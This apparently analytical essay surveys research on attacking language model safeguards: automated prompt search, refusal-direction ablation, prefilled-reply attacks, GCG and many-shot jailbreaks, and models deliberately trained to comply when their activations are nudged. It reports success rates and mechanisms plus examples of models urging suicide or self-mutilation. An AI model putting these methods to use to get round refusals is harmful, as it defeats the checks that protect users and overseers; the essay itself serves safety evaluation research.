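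The 85% that Li and colleagues call a hallucination rate is the share of misconceptions for which at least one of 25 attempts made Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct support the false claim. Like GCG's success rates, it counts targets rather than answers. If each prompt had an independent 7.3% chance of working, 25 attempts would still succeed for 85% of the targets. The supervised stage alone reached nearly 82%, so the later stages added little here.

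Some of the successes are also less alarming than the criteria suggest. One target was the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote the opening of a horror story in the first person, and the model continued it with an explanation of an enzyme in vampire saliva. For the aberrant behaviours, which Li and colleagues took from a manual of mental disorders, a typical prompt asked the model to rewrite a passage from the perspective of someone who cannot throw things away, so a model that did this was following instructions. Both results are weak evidence of how the model behaves when nobody asks it to play a part.

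### Transluce's propensity bound

Several of the same researchers work at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that published *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* in June 2025. They used reinforcement learning to train investigators to write realistic prompts for open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explained that very rare behaviours give this kind of training almost no signal. If a prompt produces the behaviour once in 100,000 answers, the investigator can double that rate and still get only failures in the answers it samples.

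Transluce's solution was the propensity bound, or PRBO. It draws answers from a separate proposal model g, which shows the behaviour more readily than the model under test. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) uses the same reward and gives the formula for one answer as

λS(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log g(y | x)

S measures how well the answer fits the description of the behaviour, and λ sets the weight on S. The other two terms lower the reward for answers that the proposal model is likely to write but the model under test would rarely write.

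The link to a rate is clearest when S is all or nothing and g produces only answers that show the behaviour. The average of p/g over answers drawn from g is then the total probability that the model under test assigns to the answers g can produce. This total can't exceed the query-level risk, and it can be lower if g misses some ways to misbehave. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log(p/g) can't exceed the logarithm of this total. So the average reward is a lower bound on the logarithm of the query-level risk.

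Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible harmful answers, each with a probability of one in ten million, so the true risk is one in 10,000. If g samples evenly from all 1,000, the bound equals the true risk. If g samples evenly from only ten of them, the bound is one in a million, which is valid but 100 times too low.

With a graded score, PRBO bounds a quantity that includes partial matches as well as perfect ones. Transluce's entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes it as a lower bound on "how often and how much" a model's responses meet the criteria. If a perfect answer scores zero and all others score below zero, the average reward is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average of e^(λS) over the model's own answers, where S is the score. The bound can therefore be higher than the rate of perfect matches. Chowdhury (2025), one of PRBO's developers, called it a bound on the probability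 of a target behaviour, which is strictly true only for an all-or-nothing score.

Transluce announced the work with an example from Qwen-2.5 14B, which had recommended cutting off a finger as a cure for writer's block.

How tight the bound is depends on the proposal model. For an all-or-nothing score, the gap is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far g's harmful answers are from the distribution of the model's own harmful answers. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured such gaps by sampling 50 million short answers from a small Qwen model for each of 20 prompts. When asked what "get sandbagged" means, the model swore in about 5.6 of every 100,000 answers. A sampler that used the best of many system prompts had a gap of 25.2, which would make the bound about 90 billion times too low. Fine-tuning on the model's own swearing answers reduced the gap to 4.3,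 which would make the bound about 70 times too low, but required 3.7 million runs of the model. Across their 21 tasks, Xun and colleagues found no method that was faithful and also needed little compute.

Transluce used different proposal models in 2025. A loose bound can still guide a search, because the investigator only has to pick the better of two prompts, but the resulting number may be a very poor estimate of the true rate.

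### Readable prompts and frequent prompts

Transluce's later work produced prompts that look much more like ordinary messages. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find over 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six recent open-weight models, each in response to a single message. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a user whose medical bills were ruining his family to end his life. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Chowdhury and colleagues then sampled many more answers for each pattern and found that the behaviour appeared in from 1% to nearly all of them. This gives an estimate of the query-level risk for these prompts, but there is no estimate of how often people send messages like them.

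The probability of a prompt under a language model, p(x), doesn't fill that gap. Frequency among users only makes sense for kinds of messages, and the probability of one text doesn't tell us how common its kind is. Any single long message is extremely improbable. If a message has 60 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one in ten, the whole message has a probability of 10^-60, whether it is an ordinary request about a spreadsheet or a bizarre request.

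The probabilities also describe the wrong population, because a language model learns from novels, encyclopaedias and computer code as well as from conversations. WildChat is closer to real use, but Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates, because a few users had sent many similar prompts, and kept only messages of 128 to 1,024 characters. These choices make sense for training an investigator, but they discard much of the information about how often people write each kind of message.

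Even if p(x) matched real users' prompts perfectly, the posterior would show only which prompts are responsible when a behaviour occurs, not how often it occurs. Suppose one behaviour occurs in one of every 1,000 conversations and another in one of every ten billion, and the same mix of prompts causes both. Dividing by p(y) removes the difference in rate, so the two posteriors are identical.

Xun and colleagues suggest a way to keep measuring how often the behaviour occurs. A language model imitates users and writes the prompts, and the model under test answers them. The measured rate depends on how well the first model imitates users, so someone still has to compare its messages with real ones.

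### What evidence of real use would add

To forecast harm from a readable prompt, an evaluator also needs to know what share of real messages are of the same kind and how often the model fails across messages of that kind. Measuring the failure rate only on the examples the search selected would overstate it, because a search keeps the wordings that fail most often.

ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At that volume, a kind of message that makes up one in ten million would appear 250 times a day. If the model fails on 1% of them, it would fail two or three times a day. If that kind makes up only one in ten billion messages, the same failure rate would produce one failure every 400 days. The evaluator could report the same prompt in both cases.

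Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for whole categories of user queries that make a model break its developer's rules. They aim for categories general enough to turn up in real use but specific enough to trigger violations reliably. A developer can also count how often queries in a category appear in its logs. OpenAI already uses AI models to review misaligned replies across millions of conversations, and developers can directly measure a new model's rate of misaligned replies by replaying real conversations with it.

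The people who build these searches mostly make claims that don't depend on such counts. Li and colleagues want prompts that humans can interpret, and they found some, although a few from the later rounds repeat "exact same words" so often that they barely read as prose. Chowdhury and colleagues offer their catalogue to developers as a list of failures they might inherit from the models they build on, and to researchers as a starting point for finding causes. Schwettmann described preliminary experiments that vary one feature of a prompt at a time to see which ones change the response. All of this is useful even if nobody ever sends the original prompt.

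Xun and colleagues' stronger argument is that behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still appear after release, and one occurrence may be enough to cause harm. If a model recommends suicide, that is a good reason to repair it before counting how often it will do so. The argument is less help to a developer deciding which of 1,300 failures to repair first.

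## Removing the refusal direction, and whether any prompt does the same

GCG and investigator models both search for text that makes a model show a behaviour. Steering changes the model's computation directly, so it can produce behaviours that no known prompt does. The best-known example is removing the refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues. Researchers disagree about whether this result is evidence of what people can make the model do through prompts alone.

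### How to find the direction and take it out

A chat model receives each message wrapped in a template, so a few fixed tokens always come between the end of the request and the start of the reply. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations at those tokens. For every layer and token position they then computed

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

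This method, called difference-of-means, gives one candidate vector per layer and position, often more than a hundred. They tested each candidate on 32 further requests of each kind and picked the one whose removal most reduced the odds of the reply opening with a typical refusal such as "I cannot". Adding that candidate also had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block the literal word "I".

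Removing the direction means setting each activation's component along it to zero:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. If an activation has a component of 3 along the direction, the formula subtracts 3 units, and everything at right angles to the direction stays as it was. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token. Adding r at a single layer has the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, then declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

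They compared the weight-editing version, which is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction while the model runs, with GCG on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. A classifier judged the answers.

| Model | No attack | GCG suffix per request | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 34.5% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
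| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 36.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.5% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | not tested | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt is text that a developer puts before the conversation. Llama-2's contains explicit safety guidelines, and with those in place the edited 70B model complied with only 4.4% of the requests. An attacker who has the weights can delete the system prompt, so the last column is the relevant one for open-weight models.

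The edit did little damage otherwise. After it, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics, down from 91.2%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, dropped consistently across models, by 2.3 points for Llama-3 70B. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse.

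Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Their cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, were typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along them still produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but removing directions left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusing. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

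Arditi and colleagues had allowed for this. They describe their paper as an existence proof of such a direction, and add that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Contrasting harmful with harmless requests can't distinguish these possibilities. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't, which targets refusal more directly.

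### From an easy edit to a claim about safety training

Arditi and colleagues conclude that their findings "underscore the brittleness of current safety fine-tuning methods". People often go further and argue that safety training left the harmful behaviour intact and only weakly blocked. They infer that a small change must be enough to produce it, and that somebody will eventually find a prompt that does.

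The experiments support the first half of that argument, since one small edit was enough to stop the model from refusing. The second half needs more evidence, because refusal can be easy to remove by editing the model's internals and still be hard to get past with a prompt.

The HarmBench results give some reason for doubt. With no system prompt, removing the direction worked on 61% to 80% of requests across the six models. GCG worked on 28% to 36% for Llama-2 and about 80% for Qwen. So the edit's success rate varies little between models that differ greatly in how well they resist a prompt search. The comparison is imperfect because GCG ran with the system prompts in place.

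Other evidence does connect the edit to prompts. The case of Qwen 1.8B showed that an optimised suffix can suppress the same direction. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads (components that copy information between tokens) that contributed most to this direction. These heads normally take information from the harmful request, but with the suffix attached they took it mostly from the suffix.

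Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a common mechanism across many kinds of jailbreak, including role-plays, poems, requests split into pieces and GCG suffixes. For each kind, they averaged the change in activations that the jailbreak caused, which gave one vector per kind. Most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, even when the texts had nothing obvious in common. They then reran jailbreaks that had worked on Vicuna 13B while subtracting one of these vectors from the model's activations. The average share of jailbreaks that still worked ranged from 0%, with the GCG vector, to 13%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left 66% working. Very different prompts therefore seem to shift the model's activations in partly the same direction, as one would expect if steering and jailbreaking work through the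 same mechanism.

### Why a steered state almost never matches a prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any prompt puts a model into the same internal state as steering does. They proved that almost surely none does. The function from prompts to activations is therefore non-surjective, meaning that it doesn't reach every point of its target space.

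Every prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so you could in principle number all prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on. At a given layer, each prompt produces one activation per token, so these natural states are countable too. But an activation is a list of real numbers, and the space of such lists is continuous. If you start at one natural state and move a random distance, the chance of landing exactly on another is zero, just as it is for whole numbers if you start at 7 and move a random distance along the number line.

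A language model is more complicated than a number line because each steered token affects the tokens after it. The proof handles this by treating the squared distance between a steered state and a natural one as a function of the model's weights and the steering vector. If the model is built from smooth components, this function is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it near every point. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set with no volume. A single example with a non-zero distance therefore shows that randomly drawn weights and a randomly drawn vector have zero probability of producing an exact match.

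Mishra and colleagues take that example from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which showed that two different prompts almost surely produce different states. That result still holds after any finite amount of ordinary training, and Mishra and colleagues use this to extend their own theorem to trained models.

Random vectors are easier to handle than difference-of-means vectors. A difference-of-means vector comes from the same weights as the states it moves, so it might exactly equal the difference between two of them. With only one harmful and one harmless prompt, it would, and adding it at the last token of the harmless prompt would exactly reproduce the harmful prompt's state. The theorem therefore requires at least two prompts of each kind. It also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position has the same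 token in every prompt of a set. Chat templates violate this last assumption as written, because they put identical tokens at the start and end of every prompt. The proof can probably be repaired, because a final token common to both sets cancels out in the step that relies on the assumption.

An adversary could also choose the vector so that the steered state matches a natural one at a particular token. Mishra and colleagues prove that the same vector almost surely fails to produce a match at the next token. Matching a prompt's states through a whole reply would require an event of probability zero at every step.

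The theorem covers adding a fixed vector, so it doesn't apply to Arditi and colleagues' removal method, which subtracts a different amount at each token. A similar argument probably works, because removal sets the component along the refusal direction to exactly zero, and that component should almost never be exactly zero in natural states.

Treating the model's stored values as real numbers is a more serious idealisation. A model that keeps 2,048 numbers per token at 16 bits each can store about 10^9,864 different states at one layer and position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^10,214 prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of them must end in the same stored state. The exact theorem therefore can't carry over unchanged to a physical computer, though this doesn't show that any prompt reaches a given steered state. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't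 cover rounding, but their experiments gave the same result on a Llama model compressed to four-bit numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same state in the large set they checked.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues then looked for matching prompts in three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They subtracted the refusal vector while the models answered ten harmful requests, and added a vector for an "evil" persona while the models answered ten ordinary questions.

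The first search used SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries each token in the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the given state, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural states in all three models, but it failed at the first token every time on steered states.

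The search was almost certain to fail, because steering also shifts the first token's state, and the only natural states at the first position are those of single tokens. SipIt also searches only prompts of the same length as the original. It would therefore miss any prompt that breaks refusal without matching the steered states from the first token on.

In a more informative side result, Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token at each position instead of an exact match, and recovered the original request with at most a few tokens changed, even when they steered harder. The model refused this reconstructed request as usual, so the natural state nearest to the steered one came from a prompt that leads to refusal rather than compliance.

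The second search allowed longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues used many-shot jailbreaking, putting between one and 64 harmful requests before the test request, each with the compliant answer that a steered model had given. They then measured how far the activations were from those of the steered model on the same request and answer. For Llama-3.2-1B, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though the model often stopped refusing with 32 or 64. Mishra and colleagues infer that many-shot jailbreaking and steering work by different means. In Qwen, Gemma and the compressed Llama, the distances rose only slightly.

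The distance they used counts differences in every direction equally, which makes the inference weaker than it looks. Suppose steering moves a plain request's state 5 units along the refusal direction. A long prompt moves it the same 5 units, but also 12 units at right angles because of the extra text. The prompted state is then 12 units from the steered one, more than twice as far as the plain request's state, even though the prompt and steering had the same effect along the refusal direction. Measuring the component along that direction separately would help to settle whether a prompt can do what steering does to refusal.

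The many-shot prompts may also not have produced the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues scored an answer as a success if it lacked common refusal phrases. In their published example, the request was for a program to hack into a secure network. With 64 examples in the prompt, the model replied with "a social media program to promote a secure network". That answer counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, but it wouldn't help anyone hack into a network.

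Three smaller searches also found no match. An automatic prompt optimiser produced a prompt that specified how the answer should begin, but the model refused. Optimised "soft" tokens, which are vectors that needn't correspond to any word, didn't reproduce the steered answers. Mishra and colleagues then put the steered answer into the prompt and told Llama-3.2-1B to copy it. The model copied it word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

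### Forcing the first word

The same paper describes a much cruder attack, which makes the reply begin with the word "Here". Like GCG, it relies on the fact that a reply which has begun to comply usually continues, but it writes the opening in directly instead of searching for a suffix that makes that opening likely. Mishra and colleagues ran it on 572 harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase.

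| Model | No attack | "Here" forced | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.498 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

The last row is the main evidence that success with steering doesn't imply success with text. The forced word never worked on the model with latent adversarial training, which uses disturbed activations, but steering removed the refusal phrases from 91% of that model's answers.

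But one attack is too little evidence to call a model safe from prompts, and Lin and colleagues did find a few jailbreaks in a model with the same kind of defence. The forced word worked almost as well as steering in the other six models in the table, with Gemma-3-1B a partial exception. Someone who saw only the steering column and predicted that a simple text attack would also succeed would have been right for six of the seven models.

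Phrase matching may also have overstated compliance. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39.7% of the requests under no attack. Angell and colleagues used a judge and found harmful answers to 1.6% of plain requests for a model of the same name. The requests were different, but a gap that wide suggests that many of the answers counted here were neither refusals nor harmful. The 0.910 could be inflated in the same way, since a steered model can also produce nonsense.

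Whether the forced word counts as a text attack depends on the interface, because the user has to write the start of the model's reply. Anyone running open weights can do this, and so can customers of a hosted model if the developer's interface accepts a partly written answer. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow this, so the attack requires more than the black-box access that most people have.

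Mishra and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report white-box control and vulnerability to prompts as separate numbers. The last row is a good reason to do so. A company that hosts the defended model faces very different risks from one that publishes its weights, and a single "jailbreakability" score would mislead at least one of them.

### What an unreachable state leaves open

Mishra and colleagues summarise the theorem as meaning that no real prompt produces "steered model behavior". This follows if behaviour means the model's exact internal state, but not if it means what the model writes.

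The theorem holds for a steering vector of any length above zero. If the refusal vector were scaled down to a billionth of its size, almost surely no prompt would produce the steered state, yet practically every reply would stay the same. So an unreachable state doesn't necessarily mean an unreachable reply. This was also true of the full-strength vector in the copying experiment, where an ordinary prompt produced the same words from a different state.

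Steering and prompting also often produce similar broad behaviours. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored how strongly models displayed a given trait under each method. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For imitations of public figures, prompting scored 89.1 and steering only 51.4, so prompts can also produce behaviour that steering produces poorly.

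A more useful theorem would concern how close a prompt can bring the model to the steered state. A model's output probabilities change continuously with its activations, so a prompt that came near enough would give almost the same reply. Mishra and colleagues leave such a theorem for future work. In their nearest-token result, the nearest natural state they found led to a refusal, so closeness should be measured in the directions that affect the answer.

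Related research suggests that the gap depends on the steering method. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treated the effect of a prompt as a kind of steering and found that popular steering methods don't imitate it faithfully. Methods that vary the strength from token to token came closer, although prompting still worked better for complicated instructions. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted a curved surface to the natural activations for simple tasks, such as finding the day four days after Monday. Adding a vector in a straight line moved outputs far from the model's natural pattern of answers, while steering along the surface kept them close to it. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) bounds the difference between the steered and prompted outputs of a single attention computation. The difference is zero on a certain set of inputs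 and grows at most in proportion to the distance from that set. The bound is for a vector built to imitate a known prompt, which is the reverse of the safety question of whether any prompt can imitate a given vector.

The same gap matters when researchers steer a model to suppress its recognition that it is being tested, because they may be studying a state the model would never enter without steering.

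### Two ways of changing one belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat prompts and steering vectors as interchangeable to a large extent. In-context learning means that a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In their account, the model behaves as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am playing a psychopath". Each example adds evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior, which is the belief held before any evidence. Both end up in one sum:

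log odds of the behaviour = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. The constants a and γ convert strength and examples into log odds, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before.

The main tests of the formula used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The prompt contained up to 128 examples answered in character, and steering pushed the model towards or away from the persona at various strengths. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, the predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual ones. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona's answer more likely than the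 alternative, with a correlation of 0.97.

Suppose, for illustration, that b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the odds become even at 36 examples, when the square root of N is 6. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. Near the boundary, a few more examples or a slightly stronger vector can change the behaviour abruptly.

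Mishra and colleagues call this account "a useful abstraction" but argue that the two methods aren't equivalent inside the model. Steering can put the model in a state that no sequence of examples reproduces, and in their many-shot experiment the states produced by the two methods moved apart. Both papers can be right, because the formula predicts the odds of an answer, and different states can give the same odds. In the illustration, 16 examples with steering and 36 without it both give even odds, though the theorem implies that the internal states almost surely differ.

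The agreement also has limits, which fit the theorem fairly well. Bigelow and colleagues found that the formula broke down at large steering strengths, and they suggest that the vector then pushes the activations out of the region where belief in the concept is defined. Steering had no clear effect on one model, Phi-4-mini, at any strength. The formula also describes averages over many questions better than it describes individual answers.

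If the same relation held for refusals, evaluators could use it to convert a steering result into an estimate of K over text. An edit that adds 2 to the log odds of compliance would have the same effect as a certain number of examples in a prompt. But the conversion depends on γ, which evaluators can only measure by trying prompts on the model in question. Bigelow and colleagues tested statements about personality and a relabelled sentiment task, where the model only had to choose an answer from a short list. The relation may not extend to writing working instructions for something dangerous, which takes many correct steps in a row.

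## Models trained to refuse until their activations are nudged

A refusal looks the same whether the model is far from complying or very close to it. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the safety that ordinary tests can certify and the weakness that appears when someone intervenes on the model. To show that this gap can exist, they built models that refuse as reliably as the original models but comply once someone adds a small fixed vector to their activations.

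### Training in a weak spot

Jiang and colleagues started from three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each, they first fine-tuned a copy on harmful answers until it complied freely. They then ran the original and the harmful copy on the same harmful requests and compared their average activations at the last token of the prompt, in the middle layer. The difference, scaled to length one, is the direction d̂. The nudge adds a multiple of it at every token:

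h′ = h + 0.06 ρ d̂

Here h is an activation at the middle layer and ρ is the average length of the original model's activations there. If that length is 100, the nudge moves each activation by 6 units. The original model behaves much the same with or without the nudge.

Next they trained another copy, which they call the dissociated model, on 4,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. Each harmful request came with a refusal and a compliant answer. The nudge stayed fixed while training changed the weights to minimise a sum of six terms:

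- Three terms preserve ordinary behaviour. They make refusals probable, penalise any drift from the original model's token probabilities, and require the refusal to beat the compliant answer by a margin when there is no nudge.
- Two terms reverse this under the nudge. They make the compliant answer probable and require it to beat the refusal by the same margin.
- One term pulls the activations in the middle layers towards those of the harmful copy, even without the nudge.

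The margin is 0.5 nats per token, so each token of the preferred answer is on average about 1.65 times as probable as a token of the other. If both answers were 20 tokens long, the preferred one would be about 22,000 times as probable. In the versions that Jiang and colleagues kept, the nudge raised compliance by 92 percentage points for Gemma, 91 for Llama and 79.5 for Qwen.

### Tests that found no difference

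The researchers call a test a static audit if it observes a model without changing it or searching for a weakness. They ran several on each original model and its dissociated version. On 60 plain harmful requests, the dissociated models complied no more often than the originals. They also did about as well as the originals on harmless questions.

Another static audit used a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. Jiang and colleagues trained it on the original model to tell refusals from compliant answers, then applied it unchanged to the dissociated model, where it worked equally well. The probe reads activations over the tokens of an answer, and the two models' refusals are much alike, so this result isn't very surprising. The dissociated models did differ from the original at the last token of the prompt, where their middle-layer activations were 98% to 99% of the way from the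 original's to the harmful copy's. But an auditor without the harmful copy wouldn't know which direction to measure.

The evidence from jailbreaks is thin. Jiang and colleagues wrapped 15 harmful requests in simple templates, such as a role-play or a claim of academic research. The original Llama complied with none and the dissociated one with five. The dissociated Gemma did slightly better than its original and the dissociated Qwen slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues attribute these differences to chance, and the p-value for Llama was 0.0625. But that is the lowest p-value possible when only five answers differ between two models, so the test was too small to show whether dissociation had an effect.

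### How large a push a failure takes

The Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) measures how much less harmless an answer becomes for a given change in activations. For one prompt it is

LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

S is a harmlessness score from a separate small model, y is the normal answer, y′ is the answer after the push, and ‖δ‖ is the length of the push. Suppose a push of length 20 lowers the harmlessness score from 2 to −1. The LVS is the drop of 3 divided by the natural logarithm of 1 + 20, which is 3.04, giving 0.99.

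The length combines the pushes at all tokens. Moving each of 16 tokens by 5 units gives a total length of 20, and moving each of 64 tokens that far gives 40. If the harmlessness score still drops by 3, the longer prompt gets an LVS of only 0.81, although every token moved equally far. The score also depends on the scale of a model's activations, so Jiang and colleagues compare each dissociated model only with its own original, taking the median over 24 prompts. A low score is reassuring only if the model refuses to begin with, because a model that already answers harmfully has no harmlessness to lose and also scores near zero.

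A large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes, so each test has a control, a random push of the same size. If the random push works as well as the chosen one, the layer is merely fragile. This control is fairly easy to beat, though, because Llama's activations have 3,072 dimensions and a random vector typically has only about 1.8% of its length along any given direction. A random push of 6% of the activation's length therefore moves the activation by only about 0.1% of that length along the harmful direction. The control can show that the direction of the push matters, but not that a push along an unrelated concept's direction would have failed.

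### What the interventions found

The bounded attack in the table searches for a push that makes the reply begin "Sure, here is how to". The perturbation budget, the largest push the test allows, equals the size of the nudge. The search isn't given the nudge's direction. Each cell lists the original model's result first and the dissociated model's second.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
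|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Probe's separation of compliance from refusal | 0.995, 0.994 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.989, 0.988 |
| Bounded attack | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Random push, same budget | 1%, 0% | 5%, 1% | 12%, 7% |
| Steering along d̂ by 6% | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
| LVS at the nudged layer | 0.22, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.08, 0.22 |
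| Fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |

The steering row mostly confirms that the training worked, since Jiang and colleagues trained the models to stop refusing when that vector is added. The bounded attack is better evidence because it had to search for a direction. The LVS row is weaker evidence for Qwen because the uncertainty interval for the difference between the two models includes zero.

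Qwen was also the most fragile. When Jiang and colleagues increased the random push to 24% of the activation's length, the dissociated Qwen complied with up to 92% of requests, depending on the layer. The dissociated Gemma and Llama still complied with none.

For the fine-tuning row, they trained each model on harmful answers and checked it every five steps, so the dissociated models may have passed 80% before step five. To rule out that the models were just recalling their construction data, they repeated the test with a previously unused dataset. The dissociated models still passed 80% first, after 13.3 steps for Gemma and five for the other two, while the originals took between 11.7 and 20.

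Each step used four examples, so five steps took 20 examples and 25 steps took 100. Someone who has the weights can easily find 20 or 100 examples. The original models were already easy to fine-tune, so the extra weakness adds little to the danger of releasing these weights. A person using a chat window can't apply the nudge. The results would matter more for misuse if an internal weakness also meant that prompts could break the model.

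### The one test through text

Jiang and colleagues tried this on the Llama pair by running GCG, the automated suffix search, with the same settings on both models. It drew harmful answers to 13 of 25 requests (52%) from the dissociated model and four (16%) from the original. Searches that produced the compliant opening took a median of 21 steps on the dissociated model and 166 on the original.

So training a weakness into the activations also made the model easier to attack with text. The five extra jailbreaks in the static audit therefore seem less likely to be due to chance. A larger set of ordinary jailbreaks might have exposed the dissociated Llama without access to its internals.

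It isn't clear which part of the training caused this. One of the six terms moved the model's activations towards the harmful copy's even without the nudge, and that alone could have made it easier for a suffix to get the model to comply. Training a version without that term would help to show whether it did. The result also comes from a single pair of models, and Jiang and colleagues say they "do not claim exploitability through prompting alone".

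### What the construction says about ordinary models

The dissociated models show that a model can pass these static audits and still fail to resist a small push to its activations. They don't show how common this weakness is, just as one model with a secret password wouldn't show that others have one.

The table's figures for the original models give some evidence about ordinary models. Under the bounded attack, Gemma complied with 3% of requests and Llama with 9%, so by this measure most of their refusals weren't close to failing. Qwen complied with 48%. An evaluator who tested only plain requests would have seen a much smaller difference between Qwen and the other two.

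Jiang and colleagues also tested five larger released models on 60 harmful requests each. The pushes had little effect on Gemma-2-9B or on a version of Llama-3-8B hardened against attacks on its activations. The standard Llama-3-8B complied with 8% of requests after a 6% push and 2% after a random one, a difference too small to be clear with only 60 requests. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear effect, complying with 27% of requests after the push and 13% after a random one. The fifth model, Dolphin, was a control whose developers had removed its safety training, and it complied with 73% of requests without a push.

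These released models had no harmful copies to compare with, so Jiang and colleagues used a direction computed from each model's own activations on harmless and harmful requests. A better direction might have revealed more weakness. The survey is small, but it gives no sign that weaknesses as strong as the trained ones are common.

Arditi and colleagues had earlier largely stopped Llama-3 8B from refusing by removing the refusal direction from every layer. Here, a 6% push along a similar direction at one layer barely affected a model of the same name. How easy a model is to steer depends on how large a change the test allows (the perturbation budget), so results that omit this budget can't be compared.

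### Does ease of steering belong to the model or the vector?

Jiang and colleagues used the same vector on two models, so the difference they found in the steering row comes from the models. Many other studies use a new vector for each model or behaviour, so if one vector works less well than another, it may just be a poor vector.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) compared several vectors on the same models. Its cleaned vector leaves out the part that lies in what it calls the sharp subspace, which it finds by analysing curvature. Qwen2.5-7B fully or partly complied with 68% of harmful requests with the standard vector and 80% with the cleaned one. Llama-3.1-8B did so with 33% and 40%. These differences are six answers out of 50 and seven out of 100, so they could partly be chance. Llama refused every request when the discarded part was used alone, so the choice of vector clearly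 can make a large difference.

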